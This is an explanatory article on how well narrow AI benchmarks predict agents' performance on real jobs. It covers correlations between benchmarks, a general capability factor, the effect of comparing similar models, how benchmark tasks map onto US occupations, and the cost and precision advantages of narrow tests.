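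GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven kinds of task and rated it higher overall. On writing programs from scratch, GPT-5 was 19 points ahead on the benchmark but 18% behind in the ratings. Ratings reflect more than correctness, since a user may dislike an agent that is slow or hard to direct. The study covers only three models, all from 2025.

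Correct steps can also be a poor guide to a correct answer within one task. *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 403 earth science tasks, such as estimating a storm's effect from weather data, satellite images and maps, and scored the tool calls and final numbers separately. Choosing the right tools and using them in the right order each had a correlation of 0.36 with the numerical score, while giving the tools the right values had a correlation of only 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model, scored 59.2 out of 100 for tool use, but only 22.9% of its answers were within the allowed error.

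The low figures probably describe individual tasks, because average tool-choice and numerical scores have a correlation of 0.86 across the 17 models. Testing tool choice is therefore a fairly good way to predict which model will give better answers overall, but a poor way to tell whether a particular answer is right. An employer who relies on an agent's work needs to know both which model is better and whether each answer is right.

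### The case for one general factor

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) found that questions that are cheap to run and need no agent can predict agent scores quite well. The study drew on about 60,000 such questions from 19 tests, including BFCL and HumanEval. For each of four agent benchmarks, it used 13 models to select the 100 most predictive questions, then predicted the score of a fourteenth model, and repeated this so that each model was the one predicted once.

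The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average, and their rank correlation with the real scores averaged 0.81. Among the four benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.79 for GAIA, which combines web search, tool use and reasoning, sometimes with images, and 0.67 for SWE-bench Verified.

However, questions can predict an ability without testing it. Of the 100 questions used to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 65 involved understanding images and only seven involved writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models already write code well, so coding questions hardly separate them. Models that are better at the image questions evidently tend to be better at repairing software too. But training a model specifically on picture puzzles would raise its predicted score and might not improve its bug fixing at all. Song and colleagues also warn that the predictions may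 fail for new kinds of model.

A narrow test predicts performance on a task better when it resembles that task. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of the visual understanding that agents need, correlates only moderately with general tests, with rank correlations of 0.44 for chart questions and 0.67 for a broad test with images. But across 12 models, its spatial planning questions have a rank correlation of 0.895 with an interactive benchmark of physical tasks.

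The success of such predictions suggests that models differ mainly in one general ability. Psychologists reached a similar idea about people more than a century ago, when they noticed that scores on very different mental tests rise and fall together. Principal component analysis measures this tendency by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures the largest possible share of the differences between test takers. If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, that share is

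share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Four unrelated tests give 25%, and four tests with a correlation of 0.90 give 92.5%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component accounted for 90% of the differences among 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. It cites an earlier study of 591 models in which the share was 66%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

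Those are mostly tests of answering questions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also includes agent benchmarks such as TheAgentCompany and OSWorld, and the general component accounts for about half of the variance. A much weaker second component, whose statistical significance is borderline, separates agent tasks from vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were Claude models and the five lowest were OpenAI's, hence the title.

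The post considers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or many unrelated abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But if there is one underlying ability, a stronger model would also be better at parts of a job that nobody tests. Otherwise, those parts would improve only if developers worked on them.

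The author takes the second component as slight evidence that the abilities are separate, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. CoworkerBench also gives some support, because its checks on whether models kept information confidential correlated only weakly with Epoch's index of general capability, although that result depends on a few models.

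### Why similar models are harder to rank

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the range of models they compare. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and warns that the figure depends on when the models came out. METR's time-horizon results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. Models released a few months apart differ much less, so small strengths in particular areas and ordinary variation between runs can change their ranking.

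There is a standard formula for the effect. Suppose two scores have a correlation r in a wide group of models, and a narrower group has a smaller spread on one of the scores. If the relationship between the scores is otherwise the same, the correlation in the narrower group is

r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

where u is the narrower group's standard deviation divided by the wider group's. With r = 0.80 and a quarter of the spread, r′ is 0.32. That is close to the Embodied Agent Arena's drop, from 0.80 to 0.34, in the correlation between spatial reasoning and planning once only the closed-weight models are compared.

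The same effect helps explain the results in *APTBench*, where six models scored within two points of each other on the knowledge test. It may also explain why General AgentBench's 0.72 for identical tasks is no higher than Epoch AI's 0.73 for different benchmarks, since General AgentBench's ten models all date from 2025.

Correlations may also have fallen because the models changed. Krakauer links a decline in the general factor to the arrival of models specialised in reasoning. On four tests, the factor accounted for 92% of the differences among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to confirm the decline, and he treats the result as provisional.

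Testing only a few models can even suggest a relationship that does not exist. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on AgentHarm, a safety benchmark in which models act as agents, with scores on R-Judge, which asks models to judge records of other agents' behavior. Across seven models, the rank correlation was −0.64, meaning that models that ranked higher on one tended to rank lower on the other. Across 18 models, it was +0.02.

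Which correlation matters depends on the question. A forecaster who wants to know whether agents in general will improve at office work can reasonably use the correlation across a wide range of models, and should expect scores on separate and combined tests to rise together. For a company choosing among this month's strongest models, the figures from similar models are a better guide, and they suggest that the company should test the candidates on its own work.

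Even a perfect correlation between benchmarks would show only that they rank models in the same order. A company could know which model is best without knowing whether it fails one job in ten or nine in ten. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that running only some of a benchmark's tasks preserves rankings better than absolute scores. It also reports that absolute scores depend on task selection, grading mistakes and the harness. GPT-5.5's very different results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index show how much the choice of tasks can matter.

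### How benchmark tasks compare with jobs

An average score predicts success at work only if the tasks resemble the work. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a different way of evaluating AI, argues that this resemblance no longer holds for general-purpose models, because people use them for so many things. To see how closely benchmarks resemble US jobs, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues mapped 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, onto the government's O*NET catalogue of occupations. A language model assigned a sample of 10,288 tasks to areas of work and to skills. On 90 examples, its choices and those of two people agreed about 90% of the time.

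The benchmarks concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, an area with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the mapped examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and legal work for 0.3%. A lack of computer-based work does not explain these small shares, since 88% of the work in management, 71% in architecture and engineering, and 70% in law is digital.

Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. They mostly test getting information and working with computers, which the researchers estimate at 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, weighted by each skill's importance in each occupation. Interacting with other people is part of most jobs but rarely appears in the tasks. About 27% of the tasks need only one skill, and about a third need four or more. A larger benchmark does not necessarily cover more kinds of work. GDPval's 220 public tasks cover 47.8% of the areas, while SWE-bench's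 2,294 tasks cover 13.0%.

These shares are approximate. The researchers stopped sampling a benchmark once further tasks added little variety, so large, repetitive benchmarks count for less than their size would suggest. The map also predates CoworkerBench and WorkWorlds, which add a little management, legal and pharmaceutical work. The researchers also acknowledge that software is useful in many occupations, so progress in programming can help in areas with few tasks of their own.

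The same study proposes a more practical measure than an average score. It counts the smallest meaningful steps in a task and calls the count its complexity, k. An agent's autonomy is then

autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }

where SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks with k steps and H is the success rate that the user requires. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of three-step tasks, 85% of four-step tasks and 60% of five-step tasks. For a user who requires 80%, its autonomy is four, and the user should split longer work into smaller pieces or supervise it.

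In software engineering, success rates fell sharply as tasks gained steps, despite the attention programming receives. Agents also had more trouble finding information and coordinating with others than with self-contained work. Counting steps ignores the dependencies between them, so four independent steps are treated as equally complex as four that each need the previous result. An integrated workflow would probably be harder than a task with the same number of independent steps.

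### What separate tests do better

When an agent fails a long task, a single score does not show which step to fix, but narrow scores often do. In *TerraBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a wrong tool in 27.5% of its failed tasks, while a small Qwen model did so in 97.0%. Tool choice therefore seems the first thing to fix in the Qwen model. Claude's failures involved wrong values and numerical errors far more often than wrong tools, so better tool choice alone would fix few of them.

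A test can also vary one feature of a simple task to find the cause of a failure. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a psychological test in which players search boxes for hidden tokens and should not reopen boxes they know are useless. The models could see all their earlier moves, so they did not have to remember them. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 with only a picture of the boxes and 0.989 with a text description as well. People who could also see their earlier moves scored about 0.98. The general factor would not have revealed this weakness, and a failed office task would have shown only a wrong result.

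Narrow tests are also much cheaper. Song and colleagues estimate that, at Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices, a BFCL question costs $0.008 and a SWE-bench Verified task $1.19. All 5,343 BFCL questions would cost about $43, and the 500 SWE-bench tasks about $595. BFCL needs only calls to the model, while SWE-bench also needs a working copy of each software project. A developer can afford to run the cheap test on every new version of a model and save the expensive one for promising versions.

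A test with more questions gives a more precise score. If a model answers half of 5,343 questions correctly, its score has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points either way. For one run through 100 simulated workdays at the same success rate, the margin is about ten points. The larger test can therefore detect a small improvement that the workday test would not, although the improvement may be in something that matters less.

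Exact grading is another advantage. A program can check the loaded-die call from BFCL instantly and give the same result every time. The model judges tried on CoworkerBench and the Remote Labor Index both passed some work that human graders rejected. With exact grading, the answer key can still be wrong, as the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro show, but engineers could find those mistakes by reading the tests.

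Separate tests are more useful for ruling an agent out than for approving it. An agent that lacks an ability the job requires will fail, however good it is at the rest, but an agent with high scores may also fail by picking the wrong file or skipping an approval. Before rejecting an agent for a low score, a buyer should check that the job really requires the tested ability. GPT-5.4, for example, completed some CocoaBench tasks without its vision tools.
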